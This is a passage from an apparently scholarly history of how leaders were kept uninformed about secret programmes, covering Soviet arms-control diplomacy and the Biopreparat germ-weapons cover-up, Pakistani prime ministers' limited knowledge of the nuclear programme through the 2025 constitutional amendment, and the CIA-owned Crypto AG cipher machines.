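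The weapons' names were American too. In another session, also published by the National Security Archive, Dobrynin said that his telegrams to Moscow called one Soviet bomber by its NATO name, Backfire, because the Soviet name, Tu-22M, was secret and he did not know it. He saw the aircraft only in a photograph in an American magazine. He once asked the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, why negotiators could not visit a factory or an airfield to see the bombers they were discussing. Such visits were impossible because the bombers were top secret.

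When Dobrynin came home, friends in the General Staff and the KGB, the Soviet security service, told him a few things about weapons, adding, "Please don't tell anyone that I told you." He went back to Washington knowing something about some weapons but not how they fit together, and tried to learn the rest from the Americans. Sometimes Moscow told him to ask them questions. He said these were really his own questions, because he was trying to find out what was going on.

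Dobrynin told some of this for laughs. He claimed someone once had to explain to Gromyko how missiles fly without a propeller, and he admitted to exaggerating when he said Soviet diplomats just repeated the same answers. He also had a reason to blame the generals for diplomacy he himself called simple. But two former Soviet generals who took part in the conference, Nikolai Detinov and Viktor Starodubov, also described a closed system, and Dobrynin said he agreed with their account. Wolfe had described the same ignorance from the American side seventeen years earlier.

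Dobrynin thought the ignorance had made the talks harder. He had never heard anything about Soviet military doctrine beyond the claim that the country was always on the defensive, so he could not explain it to anyone. He found it ironic that each side had feared a first strike that, he now believed, neither had intended. He said the two sides could have settled many issues on the spot if this had been clear from the beginning.

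Harold Brown, defense secretary under Jimmy Carter, was less sure. He had worried mainly about a crisis in which a Soviet military planner gave political leaders a convincing briefing in favour of striking first. Better-informed diplomats would not have removed that danger, but they might have helped Washington judge how likely it was.

### The Five

The Politburo did have a body for settling arms control policy, the "Five", which it set up in 1969 to supervise the negotiations. Savel'yev and Detinov (1995) describe it in *The Big Five*, drawing on their own part in its work from 1969 to 1991. Its members were the heads of the Defence Ministry, the Foreign Ministry, the KGB and the defence industry, and a senior party official. A lower-level group, the "Little Five", coordinated the work among the same agencies. The Five was so secret that in 1977 Wolfe, a specialist on Soviet defence, could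 report only that some analysts suspected such a committee might exist.

CNA (2024), an American research organisation, cites the two groups as an example of a fully engaged interagency process, and finds nothing comparable for arms control in Russia today. Dobrynin agreed that the Five had done the diplomats "a great service". But diplomats who sat on the committee still did not get the facts about weapons. His colleague Georgy Kornienko took part in the Five and knew a little more than other diplomats, but Dobrynin found his knowledge shaky when the two discussed weapons. Dobrynin joined the committee's discussions himself after he became a party secretary in 1986. He recalled the officers making clear to everyone that they had all the knowledge and that the others were there to talk about relations with Washington.

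This monopoly gave the military most of the influence over the Soviet position. If a general said five missiles of one type should count as equal to one of another, a diplomat who did not know the range or payload of either had no argument against it. Dobrynin said he could not have told Detinov which missile to ban, or proposed a ratio of his own. The diplomats therefore discussed the balance of weapons and hardly touched on the balance of interests. If the Americans had more of something, the Soviet side insisted on reaching the same level. Moscow often instructed Dobrynin to refuse any compromise on a point but did not tell him what it really wanted.

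Dobrynin did not accuse the officers of bad faith, and he wondered whether those at the talks knew all the facts. Marshal Andrei Grechko, the defence minister until 1976, opposed giving up anything because of what he had learned in the Second World War.

The military's monopoly does not explain every Soviet refusal. In March 1977 Moscow rejected Carter's proposal for deep cuts without making a counter-offer, which Gromyko later admitted was a mistake. Dobrynin, who had warned Moscow that the proposal was coming, gave political reasons for the rejection. He said Carter was moving away from the understanding reached at Vladivostok in 1974, and Brezhnev was angry about American support for Soviet dissidents.

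The party leaders also seem to have accepted the arrangement. Brezhnev chaired the Defence Council, where senior politicians met the high command, so he could get military facts that Dobrynin could not. In Feaver's terms, the officers were not shirking if their principals in the Politburo wanted diplomats to know so little. But the secrecy put the Politburo at a disadvantage, because nobody outside the armed forces could tell it when a general's figures were wrong or his demands unnecessary.

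The diplomats' position slowly improved. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *The Soviet style of negotiation*, American negotiators found by 1985 that Soviet civilians knew much more about American weapons than before and had more control over the talks than the officers did. The American delegation still tended to know more about both arsenals. Under Mikhail Gorbachev, who became party leader that year, the Foreign Ministry and a group of civilian experts began to challenge the military's control of defence policy, but they had much less success with biological weapons.

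### Biopreparat and the treaty of 1972

The United States renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and then destroyed its stocks, although the CIA secretly kept some banned toxins. Britain proposed an international ban, which the Soviet Union at first opposed. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, describes how Moscow changed its mind in 1971 and settled the final text with Washington. The two governments removed a ban on research and a provision for on-site inspections from the British draft. The resulting Biological Weapons Convention banned member countries from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring such weapons. Countries signed it in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975.

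At the end of 1971, a few months before the Biological Weapons Convention was signed, the Soviet leadership under Brezhnev approved a huge expansion of the country's biological weapons programme, which dated from 1928. The Politburo of the time cannot have been deceived about the programme, because it approved both the programme and the treaty outlawing it at almost the same time. Later leaders inherited the programme along with the treaty.

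A new organisation called Biopreparat did much of the work. It was nominally civilian, so the programme had a cover story: its laboratories and fermentation plants were for making vaccines and medicines. Foreigners had little chance of disproving this, since the treaty allowed research and provided for no inspections. The defence, agriculture and health ministries ran other parts of the programme. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities in all, as well as a test site on an island in the Aral Sea.

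At least seven or eight plants were ready to begin production if a major war with the United States seemed likely. They could have made thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of receiving the order. By 1990 Soviet scientists had tested thirteen agents and the means of delivering them. They were also using genetic engineering to develop new strains, but the stockpile still contained only older ones. The bombers that carried these weapons could not reach any part of the United States except Alaska, so the likely targets were China and NATO forces in Europe. Leitenberg found no evidence for reports that the Soviet Union had put biological warheads on intercontinental missiles.

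Leitenberg names three groups that kept the programme going: a few senior scientists at the Academy of Sciences, a directorate of the General Staff, and officials of the Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinated weapons production. Wolfe noted in 1977 that the Soviet government had never published the commission's membership.

American disinformation may have given these groups an argument. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological weapons. After November 1969 they used a double agent to pass on claims that the United States was secretly continuing its biological programme, without telling other American agencies. The National Security Council and the CIA discovered this only in early 1971, and the operation ended by mid-year. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the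 operation had not influenced the decision to violate the treaty. Soviet party papers from 1986 to 1992 do not mention it, but they were written long after the decision.

### The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk

An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Ural Mountains. Soviet officials insisted that it had natural causes, such as tainted meat, but Western governments suspected an accident at a nearby military biological weapons facility. Scientists who mapped the cases in the early 1990s found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the facility.

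Soviet officials were still defending the tainted-meat story ten years later, and some of their papers on the subject survive. Vitaly Katayev, a staff member of the party's Central Committee, kept thousands of pages about arms control and the defence industry, which are now at Stanford University. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) describes eight of these documents, which officials wrote without expecting outsiders to read them.

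In late October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the main institutes in the Biopreparat system, defected to Britain and began to describe the system's size and its work on genetically engineered germs. The British told the Americans, but President George Bush did not raise the subject when he met Gorbachev at Malta in early December.

Soviet officials realised what Pasechnik could reveal. A draft note of 19 December mentioned persistent questions about Sverdlovsk at home and abroad, and recorded that senior officials had decided to keep to the natural explanation. The same note hinted that the military compound might have been involved in the outbreak, so some of the people maintaining the natural explanation had reason to doubt it.

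### The Foreign Ministry tries a little openness

On 5 January 1990 Eduard Shevardnadze's Foreign Ministry sent a draft Central Committee resolution to fifteen people. It proposed telling the West that Moscow was investigating the accident at Sverdlovsk, and exchanging some information with the United States about the accident and other biological weapons questions. The draft was far from a confession, but even the word "accident" contradicted the official account.

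The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected in writing five days later that there had been no accident at the military compound. He also opposed any exchange of information with the Americans because it would contradict the Soviet Union's earlier statements that it had never had biological weapons.

Yazov's second argument applied whether or not those statements were true. Each denial had become a reason for the next, because a minister who wanted to stop would have had to admit that his predecessors had lied. Fear of leaks could hardly have been the main concern by then, since Pasechnik had been in British hands for more than two months.

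The next day the Foreign Ministry withdrew the passage from the draft, and Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, called it "unfortunate ambiguous wording". Karpov had sent it to only fifteen people, all inside the Soviet government, but Katayev and another member of the party staff said he should not have circulated it at all, since he had "no right to disclose" information about biological weapons.

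### Zaikov's letter to Gorbachev

On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors in Moscow, Rodric Braithwaite and Jack Matlock, delivered a joint protest to Alexander Bessmertnykh, Shevardnadze's first deputy. They told him that their governments had information about a large secret programme. The May date is more likely than the mid-March date Leitenberg gives, because Bessmertnykh's notes of the conversation survive in Katayev's papers and the Soviet leadership reacted the next day.

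At Gorbachev's request, Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the defence industry, responded in a letter to Gorbachev and Shevardnadze on 15 May. Hoffman finds that Zaikov gave a very selective account of the programme's history and activities, and concludes from the letter that Soviet officials were lying to each other and their president as well as to the world.

The letter nevertheless gave Gorbachev some details, so he could no longer claim that nobody had told him about the programme. He also had reason to suspect that it was incomplete, because the British and American governments had just given him a different account after questioning a former head of one of the institutes. Gorbachev himself relied for information on the Politburo member who oversaw the industry that had built the institutes.

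Shevardnadze received the letter too. Two days later he rode to the monastery at Zagorsk, north-east of Moscow, with the American secretary of state, James Baker, and only two interpreters in the car. Baker gave him a paper on what the Americans knew. As Baker recalled it, Shevardnadze replied that "he didn't think it could be so, but he would check it out". Shevardnadze may have believed Zaikov's version at that point, though he already knew the subject was serious enough for a letter to the president.

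By the summer that excuse was less convincing. Baker gave Shevardnadze a second paper in July, and officials met in Zaikov's office on 27 and 30 July to write his reply. When Shevardnadze met Baker in Siberia at the beginning of August, his talking points included the sentence "We have no biological weapons." His ministry had proposed a little openness in January, but he was now presenting the cover story in person. In his memoirs he mentioned an unpleasant story that might have made Baker doubt his honesty, but declined to tell it, adding that "lying is always unproductive".

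### How much Gorbachev knew

Historians agree that Gorbachev learned something from Zaikov's letter, but they disagree about what he knew before it. Hoffman regards his earlier role as unclear. Leitenberg writes that Politburo documents prove "with absolute certainty" that Gorbachev knew of an illegal offensive programme, and that he repeatedly denied its existence to Bush, Baker and the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher.

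Leitenberg's evidence goes back to November 1986, when officials began to discuss the programme under the name "Special Problems". They proposed destroying the stockpiles and keeping everything else, though the destruction apparently began only in late 1989. Gorbachev led the Politburo throughout this period, and it is hard to believe he never heard of the subject.

Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who defected to the United States in 1992, wrote in his 1999 memoir, *Biohazard*, that soon after coming to power Gorbachev approved a five-year plan to expand the biological weapons programme. Alibek was well placed to know about such a plan, but he was writing more than ten years later, and historians have not found the signed document. Even if Gorbachev signed it, he may not have read a full description of what the money would buy, since officials used vague terms such as "Special Problems"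 in their own papers.

Leitenberg also believes that military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo. This is consistent with his claim that Gorbachev knew, because a leader can know that a programme exists without knowing its size, its reserve plants or what happened at Sverdlovsk. Most likely, Gorbachev knew before 1990 that the country had some kind of illegal programme, and officials hid much of its scale from him. In Pozen's terms it was a fairly shallow secret, and he could have asked more about it than he seems to have.

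The question matters less after the letter. By Leitenberg's count, senior British and American officials pressed Gorbachev or Shevardnadze to close the programme up to fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Bush raised it privately with Gorbachev at Camp David on 2 June 1990. Gorbachev had the power to send his own people into the laboratories. He agreed to let British and American experts visit some sites in January 1991, and the visits made them more suspicious.

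Gorbachev may have judged that he could not risk a fight with the military, and he had good reason to fear that the armed forces would resist if he tried to punish them. The Soviet Union was losing its allies in Eastern Europe, food was short in Moscow, and the Baltic republics were demanding independence. Gorbachev had also moved closer to the hard-liners in the government, several of whom, including Yazov, tried to overthrow him in August 1991.

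### Yeltsin's decree

Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, took over most of the biological weapons programme when the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991. He had been the party chief in Sverdlovsk during the anthrax outbreak. In January 1992 military officials advised him to continue the work. He instead admitted publicly, under American pressure, that the Soviet Union had had an offensive programme and that it had lasted until March 1992. In May he told a Russian newspaper that the military had caused the outbreak.

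Yeltsin also promised the American president and the British prime minister that he would abolish the programme and dismiss the officers who had run it. On 11 April 1992 he signed a decree that banned work that violated the treaty. But he left the same military officials in their posts, so the people who had hidden the programme for years were responsible for ending it. Leitenberg thinks Yeltsin assumed that a decree would be enough and then lost interest, despite repeated appeals from President Bill Clinton.

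More scientists defected, and by September 1992 the British and American governments had concluded that the biological weapons work was continuing. They pressed Russia into a joint agreement, the Trilateral Statement, in which it promised to open the Defence Ministry's biological facilities to visitors. Russian negotiators then dragged out the talks on arranging the visits, and the talks ended without result in 1996.

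Foreigners had more success with the civilian part of the programme. American and European aid paid to convert the institutes of Biopreparat and the agriculture ministry to commercial and scientific work. Visitors could see what the staff were doing, and Leitenberg is satisfied that their work became legitimate. He also found that almost no weapons technology had spread to other countries.

When Leitenberg wrote in 2014, the three main military laboratories were still closed to foreigners, and he could not say whether or when the offensive programme had ended. A 2012 article by Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, also troubled him because it listed "genetic" weapons among future technologies for Russia to develop. That one word is weak evidence of a programme, though nobody in the Russian government withdrew or explained it. After questioning Russia's compliance with the treaty for years,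 the US State Department stated in 2021 that Russia still had an offensive biological weapons programme, which Russia denies.

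## Pakistan's nuclear programme and its elected prime ministers, since 1988

In June 1989, Benazir Bhutto visited Washington as prime minister of Pakistan, where the CIA briefed her on what it knew about her own country's nuclear programme and showed her a model of a Pakistani bomb. Unlike Gorbachev, who could have sent his own inspectors into the Soviet germ-weapons laboratories, Bhutto had taken office on the understanding that she would leave the bomb to the president and the army. She later gave several conflicting accounts of how much she had known.

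### From Zulfikar Ali Bhutto to the generals

Her father, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, started the weapons programme as a civilian leader. In 1971 Pakistan lost a war with India and with it the eastern half of the country, now Bangladesh. According to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010), Bhutto secretly decided to seek nuclear weapons the next year. Munir Ahmad Khan, the head of the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, reported directly to him. In 1975 the metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan came home from the Netherlands with stolen plans for gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Bhutto put him in charge of building a centrifuge plant.

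General Zia ul-Haq overthrew Bhutto in July 1977, and his government hanged Bhutto in 1979 after a disputed murder trial. Zia ruled as both president and army chief, so control of the programme moved to those two offices. He restored the post of prime minister in 1985, but the prime minister was "largely powerless", according to Robert Oakley, who worked on South Asia at the White House and later became US ambassador to Pakistan. Oakley was speaking in an oral history for ADST, an American diplomatic archive.

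Few officials knew about the bomb programme. In July 1982 American diplomats confronted Zia with evidence that Pakistan had tried to have weapons components made abroad. According to a US State Department cable, Zia replied that he and his advisers knew nothing about it. One of the advisers in the room was the finance minister, Ghulam Ishaq Khan, who would be president when Benazir Bhutto came to power.

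### The terms of December 1988

Zia died in a plane crash in August 1988. Ishaq Khan became acting president and General Mirza Aslam Beg became army chief. In November Bhutto's party won the most seats in parliament but not a majority, and she needed the two men's consent to form a government. According to a CIA paper of 22 November, which The News International quoted in 2017, Bhutto had told American diplomats that she had courted the generals by promising not to touch the army's budget, challenge its policy in Afghanistan or slow the nuclear programme. In *Benazir and the Bomb* (1999), the journalist Emily MacFarquhar writes that Bhutto had to cede authority over the programme to the president and the army as a condition of taking power.

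Bhutto had therefore accepted some loss of control, but she had not agreed to be kept ignorant of the programme by promising not to slow it. In a 2004 interview with the journalist Shyam Bhatia, she said that the president and the army "tried to keep me out". When she asked Beg about the programme, he told her it was the president's business, and Ishaq Khan told her she had no need to know. She thought a prime minister who accepted this would be "a glorified municipal mayor".

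Bhutto then telephoned Munir Ahmad Khan, whom she knew well, and he and A. Q. Khan came to see her. She could not give orders to the army, but she could sack the scientists, or take the matter to parliament or the press. According to Bhutto, the president called her within hours, and they agreed to set up a committee of the president, prime minister and army chief, which would summon the scientists when it wanted a briefing.

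If this is accurate, Bhutto got past the need-to-know rule in her first weeks in office by going around the people applying it. A 2016 article in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn also reports that officials kept her isolated from the programme and that she turned to the scientists, which infuriated the president. But the article may well rely on her own recollections.

### The CIA's model bomb

Bhutto's visit to Washington in June 1989 came at an awkward time for both governments. Under the Pressler Amendment of 1985, Pakistan could receive American aid only if the US president certified each year that it had no nuclear weapon. The United States had been lenient while it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan, but the last Soviet troops had left in February.

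The journalist Seymour Hersh reported in *On the Nuclear Edge* (1993) that the CIA director, William Webster, gave Bhutto a detailed briefing on the Pakistani programme and had her shown the model. President George Bush told her that he would certify Pakistan that year, but could not do so in 1990 unless her government stopped short of making bomb cores. He also offered to sell her sixty F-16 fighters. Mark Siegel, an American lobbyist for Pakistan who was close to Bhutto, told Hersh that the briefing was more detailed than anything she had heard at home and showed that "the military was doing it behind her back".

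MacFarquhar dates the briefing to the day before Bhutto addressed a joint session of Congress. In the speech she declared that "we do not possess nor do we intend to make a nuclear device", and the audience cheered.

The American government had also been misleading Congress. Richard Kerr, the CIA's deputy director at the time, told Hersh that the intelligence had justified refusing certification from 1987 onward. Hersh found that officials of the Reagan and Bush administrations had not told Congress about most of Pakistan's illegal purchases of nuclear equipment in the United States, because they feared Congress would cut off the aid that kept the Afghan war going. Richard Barlow, an analyst who objected to the misleading briefings, said the Pentagon had forced him out in retaliation. Most of the legislators who applauded Bhutto therefore had little way of knowing that her assurance was doubtful.

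### How much Bhutto already knew

Siegel had reason to present his client, Bhutto, as a victim of the generals, and other evidence suggests that she knew a good deal before she reached Washington. MacFarquhar writes that Bhutto already knew her assurances were hollow, and quotes Beg's later remark that she was "putting on a show for the Americans". Beg was her political opponent by then, and his remark spread some of the blame to her for a deception that had mainly protected his programme.

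Bhutto's own interviews cast more doubt on Siegel's version. She told Bhatia that Pakistan had bomb components by 1989 and that "it was only a question" of putting them together. She also said the scientists had insisted on a "cold test" before she gave the West any guarantees, and had finished it by March 1989. A cold test sets off a bomb's ordinary explosives without the nuclear core, to check that the mechanism works. In Arms Control Wonk's *Bhutto Interview with VOA* (2005), she recalled learning when she took office that Pakistan had the components but had not assembled them, and asked whether a chicken in separate parts is still a chicken.

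On this account, the first half of her statement to Congress, that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device, was true only in the sense that nobody had put the parts together.

In these interviews, Bhutto had something to gain from saying that she had helped to run the programme, because by 2004 Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons and most Pakistanis were proud of them. In 1989 and 1990, when she needed American aid, it had suited her better to seem uninvolved, so she may have understated her role then and exaggerated it later.

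MacFarquhar also credits Bhutto with the first big nuclear decision of her term, a cut in the level to which Pakistan enriched its uranium. Bhutto told Bhatia that the level fell from 93 to 60 percent. A prime minister who could order this had some power over the programme, but the cut was smaller than it sounds. In natural uranium, about seven atoms in every thousand are uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs. A plant that loses none of these must remove about 988 of the other 993 atoms to reach 60 percent, and only about four more to reach 93 percent. Nearly all the work is therefore done by the time the uranium reaches 60 percent, and Bhutto acknowledged that Pakistan could always resume enriching to the higher level.

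The cut may not have taken place. According to the 2016 article in Dawn, Bhutto had documents prepared to show that the programme was capped, while enrichment "continued unabated". She was also poorly placed to check, because although she had a seat on the committee by then, she still depended on others for the technical facts. She told Bhatia that American satellites could verify the limit by detecting the speed of the centrifuges, which satellites cannot do, and she could not remember who had told her this.

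### Out of the loop in 1990

An uprising against Indian rule in Kashmir, which India and Pakistan both claim, brought the two countries close to war in early 1990. In the spring, according to Hersh, American intelligence learned that Beg had authorised technicians to assemble nuclear weapons. Some analysts believed that Pakistan had then loaded them on F-16s. In May Bush sent his deputy national security adviser, Robert Gates, to calm both governments. Kerr called the crisis the most dangerous nuclear situation he had faced.

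Oakley, then ambassador in Islamabad, disagreed, telling Hersh that the Americans never had hard evidence of warheads at an airbase and that the analysts in Washington were overwrought. Abraham (1993), in *Indo-Pakistan Nuclear “Crisis”, CIA and Mr. Hersh*, also treats the nuclear crisis as merely alleged. MacFarquhar reports that American analysts were much more confident that Pakistan had broken the 1989 understanding, probably by resuming bomb-grade enrichment and shaping the uranium into cores.

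Bhutto later told ABC television that she had been out of the nuclear loop. In her interview with Bhatia, she said that Oakley had warned her in the summer of 1990 that Pakistan was "crossing the line", and that she had then asked Ishaq Khan to call a meeting of the nuclear committee so that she could question the scientists. By her account, he postponed the meeting until she returned from a foreign tour, scheduled it for the end of July, and cancelled it the day before. He dismissed her government on 6 August. She believed that he and the army had sabotaged the meeting because she "would find out".

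MacFarquhar suspects that Bhutto's ignorance was "more a matter of not wanting to know", and points out that she made herself unavailable when Gates came. Hersh reports that American analysts were also unsure whether others had cut her out of nuclear planning or she had removed herself. Being able to say she knew nothing gave Bhutto some plausible deniability with Washington and spared her another fight with the army. Bhutto explained that officials kept telling her Gates would meet her in one foreign capital or another, but he never did. However, she remembered his trip as being in July, two months after it happened, so her memory of the sequence is unreliable.

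Her public statements reveal little about what she knew. While campaigning in October 1990, she denounced American complaints about the programme, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Sad March of the Bomb*. If she believed that the generals had crossed the line without her knowledge, she did not tell voters. Bush stopped aid to Pakistan that month.

Bhutto most likely knew from early 1989 that Pakistan could assemble a bomb quickly, and had no part in the decision to go further in 1990. It is fair to call her "out of the loop" on that decision, but not on the programme as a whole. In Pozen's terms, the programme was a shallow secret to her, but the new work on cores was a deep one until Oakley mentioned it.

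When Bhutto returned to office in October 1993, she asked what line Pakistan had crossed. One explanation she heard was that some bomb cores had decayed and the scientists had enriched more uranium to replace them. She told Bhatia that the scientists should have asked the committee's permission first. The president and the army were friendlier to her now, but civilians had even less control over the programme than before. In July 1993 President Ishaq Khan and Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif had both resigned and passed responsibility for it to the army chief, according to *Eating Grass* by Feroz Hassan Khan, a retired brigadier who helped to manage the programme.

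### Clinton's question to Sharif

Sharif had less reason than Bhutto to claim ignorance of the programme in general. When he announced in 1994 that Pakistan had the bomb, a diplomat told The Independent that the president and the army chief would have kept him informed while he was prime minister. He returned to power in 1997 and ordered Pakistan's nuclear tests in May 1998, two weeks after India's.

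A year later Pakistani troops occupied mountain positions on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir, near the town of Kargil. India began to drive them out, and Sharif flew to Washington to ask President Bill Clinton for help. They met on 4 July 1999 at Blair House, the president's guest house. Bruce Riedel, Clinton's adviser on South Asia, was the only other person at their private talks, which he described in *American diplomacy and the 1999 Kargil Summit at Blair House*, an essay first published in 2002. Sharif tried more than once to get Riedel to leave the room, according to Outlook India's *Excerpts* from a later account.

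According to Dawn's summary of the essay, Clinton asked Sharif whether he knew that his military was preparing its nuclear missiles, and reminded him how close the United States and the Soviet Union had come to war over Cuba in 1962. Clinton began to say what would happen if even one bomb fell, and Sharif finished the sentence by saying it would be a catastrophe. Clinton then asked whether Sharif had ordered the preparations. Sharif said he had not and was against them, but feared for his life in Pakistan. Soon afterwards he signed a statement agreeing to withdraw the troops.

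Riedel did not explain how the Americans knew about the missiles or what the preparations involved. John Pike, an outside analyst, suggested that American intelligence could have noticed trucks moving missiles from their base at Sargodha. In 2015 Riedel added that the CIA's daily brief on the morning of the meeting had warned that Pakistan was preparing nuclear weapons "for deployment and possible use", according to the Independent article *Kargil war*.

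Pervez Musharraf, the army chief who had planned the Kargil operation, denied the story in his 2006 memoir. He wrote that Pakistan could not yet deploy nuclear weapons in the field in 1999 and that talk of preparing to use them was preposterous. He had a strong motive to deny it, since the story implied that he had risked a nuclear war without his prime minister's approval. But Pakistan had tested its bombs only a year earlier, and even if the army did move missiles, it may have done so to protect them from an Indian air strike rather than to prepare to use them.

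Riedel reports that Sharif denied giving the order, which leaves open whether he had heard about the preparations from someone else. Sharif also had good reason to blame the army, because he was asking Clinton to rescue him from a failing war. He maintained that the army had not told him in advance about the Kargil operation either, while Musharraf listed briefings at which he said it had. According to another report in Dawn, Riedel wrote that Washington could not tell who was "calling the shots" in Islamabad.

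The claim that the missiles moved without Sharif's order therefore depends on one witness's account of what Sharif said and on unpublished intelligence. Riedel had less to gain from the claim than Sharif or Musharraf did. In October 1999 Sharif tried to dismiss Musharraf, and the army overthrew him.

### A. Q. Khan's customers

While prime ministers struggled to learn about the programme, A. Q. Khan was selling its technology abroad. From the late 1980s his network supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, and later to North Korea and Libya, which also received a bomb design. In October 2003 American and European officials stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and the Libyan government soon revealed the rest of its dealings with the network. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, saying he had acted without the government's authorisation. Musharraf, by then president,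 pardoned him the next day.

The pardon and the confession suited Musharraf because they cleared the army. Khan later retracted the confession. In 2008 he told reporters that the army had supervised a shipment of centrifuges to North Korea in 2000 and that Musharraf must have known. The government denied this. Khan was under house arrest and wanted his freedom, so he, like Musharraf, had a personal interest in which account was believed.

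Bhutto's description of the laboratories makes it harder to believe that Khan acted alone. She told Bhatia that before 1993 the army had guarded them only from outside, and that a major general then posted security staff inside so that no scientist could "do anything independently without being monitored". Most of the sales to Libya and North Korea came later, so either the monitoring failed badly or some officers knew what was leaving the country.

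But the guards could not have seen everything. Khan had spent years smuggling equipment into Pakistan through foreign dealers, and he used some of the same dealers to sell it. A factory in Malaysia made many of the parts for Libya, so those parts never passed through a Pakistani laboratory. The guards' main job was to keep spies out, and they may also have been reluctant to question Khan, a national hero, about his luggage.

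It is even less clear what the prime ministers knew. Dawn's *N-plan not financed by Muslim states* mentions a media report that Beg had told Sharif, then prime minister, about a deal to sell nuclear technology to Iran for $12 billion. Bhutto would not confirm the report and said that she had not been in government at the time. She told Bhatia that she had gone to North Korea herself in 1993 to obtain missile technology. Some American officials later suspected that Pakistan had paid for missiles with centrifuges, but Pakistani officials insisted that it had paid in cash.

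Pakistan never let foreign investigators question Khan. In September 2007 Bhutto said that she would allow inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency to do so if she returned to power. Dawn's *Benazir reaffirms stance on Dr Khan* reports that her statement outraged government and opposition leaders. An assassin killed her that December, and Khan died in 2021.

### The National Command Authority and the amendment of 2025

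In February 2000 Musharraf's government created the National Command Authority, a body of senior ministers and military chiefs that decides on the development and use of nuclear weapons. Its secretariat, the Strategic Plans Division, manages the arsenal from day to day under a serving or retired general. Musharraf chaired the authority. In November 2009 his civilian successor as president, Benazir Bhutto's widower Asif Ali Zardari, gave the chair to the prime minister, and parliament confirmed the arrangement by law in 2010. This gave prime ministers a legal right to preside over nuclear decisions, which Bhutto had lacked, although the division's officers still prepared the papers for those decisions.

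Parliament changed the military side of this arrangement on 13 November 2025, when it passed the 27th Constitutional Amendment. The amendment made the army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, chief of defence forces as well, with authority over the navy and air force. It abolished the post of chairman of the joint chiefs, which an officer of any service could hold, and created a commander of the National Strategic Command. Dawn's *One chief to rule all military services* (2025) called the plan a leap towards military centralisation.

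The prime minister appoints the new commander, but on the recommendation of the army chief and the chief of defence forces, and Munir holds both posts. According to The Express Tribune's *PM promotes Gen Aamer Raza to four-star rank* (2026), the commander serves for three years and can serve three more if the chief of defence forces recommends it. No court may hear a challenge to the appointment. Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif, Nawaz Sharif's younger brother, named General Aamer Raza on 24 July 2026. Raza had been chief of the general staff under Munir, and he called on Munir when he took office three days later, according to The Express Tribune's *General Syed Aamer Raza assumes office* (2026).

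Analysts disagree about how the 27th amendment affects civilian control. Chatham House's *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) holds that Munir will have full command over the Strategic Plans Division and with it the stockpile. An Asia Times article responding to similar criticism argues that the prime minister still chairs the National Command Authority, that the division is still its secretariat, and that nothing in the amendment authorises a uniformed officer to use nuclear weapons.

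Asia Times is right about the text, but the disputes of 1990 and 1999 were not about who could order a nuclear attack. They were about whether officers had made cores or moved missiles without telling the prime minister. A prime minister who wants to find out about such preparations today depends on a commander who needs the army chief's recommendation to get the job and to keep it for a second term. Officers also have less to fear if they hide something. Feaver argued that they are more likely to do so when they do not expect punishment, and the amendment gives five-star officers such as Munir lifelong constitutional protection, according to Dawn's *How does the 27th Constitutional Amendment Bill change the military leadership structure?*

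## Rigged cipher machines and the Swiss government, 1993–2021

For about 26 years, the heads of Switzerland's foreign intelligence service hid from defence ministers that the CIA owned Crypto AG and that the Swiss service was using weaknesses in the company's cipher machines to read other countries' messages. They did so even though nobody disputed the ministers' authority over the service. Benazir Bhutto, by contrast, had to bargain with Pakistan's army over what she could know about the country's nuclear programme.

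Most of the evidence comes from the GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the public report of a parliamentary inspection. The GPDel is a delegation of six members of parliament who oversee the intelligence services and can demand any secret document. They questioned 32 current and former officials and read the services' operational files. The former federal judge Niklaus Oberholzer wrote them a longer account, about 90 pages, but it is secret, so outsiders cannot check how the Swiss service first got its information.

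### The company and its owners

Crypto AG, based in the canton of Zug, made machines that governments used to encrypt their messages. According to Swissinfo's *Ex-cabinet members had knowledge of Crypto business dealings, say papers*, the company sold them to around 100 countries, including Iran, India, Pakistan and several in Latin America. Its Swedish owner, Boris Hagelin, had cooperated with American intelligence since the 1950s. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the company. The BND withdrew at the end of 1993. The CIA stayed until 2018, when it sold off the company's assets, as the Washington Post later reported.

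Being based in Switzerland helped the company's sales because the country was neutral, and governments that would have distrusted an American supplier had little reason to suspect a Swiss one. The company exported both "strong" and "weak" machines. The GPDel concluded that the company had never supplied weak machines to the Swiss authorities, who could inspect what they bought and influence the design.

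### How a weakened cipher works

A cipher machine scrambles a message with a secret key that the customer chooses. An eavesdropper who knows how the machine works can try one key after another until readable text appears. A key of *n* binary digits, or bits, has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try. A sound machine has far too many keys to try and allows no quicker method, but the maker of a weakened machine has left a shortcut that the customer cannot see.

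The following example is hypothetical and does not describe Crypto AG's actual design. Suppose a cipher machine takes an 80-bit key. An eavesdropper who tests a billion keys a second would need about 38 million years to try all 2⁸⁰ possible keys. But if the machine really uses only the first 40 bits and calculates the other 40 from them by a secret rule, an eavesdropper who knows the rule has only 2⁴⁰ keys to try, about 1.1 trillion, and can test them all in about 18 minutes.

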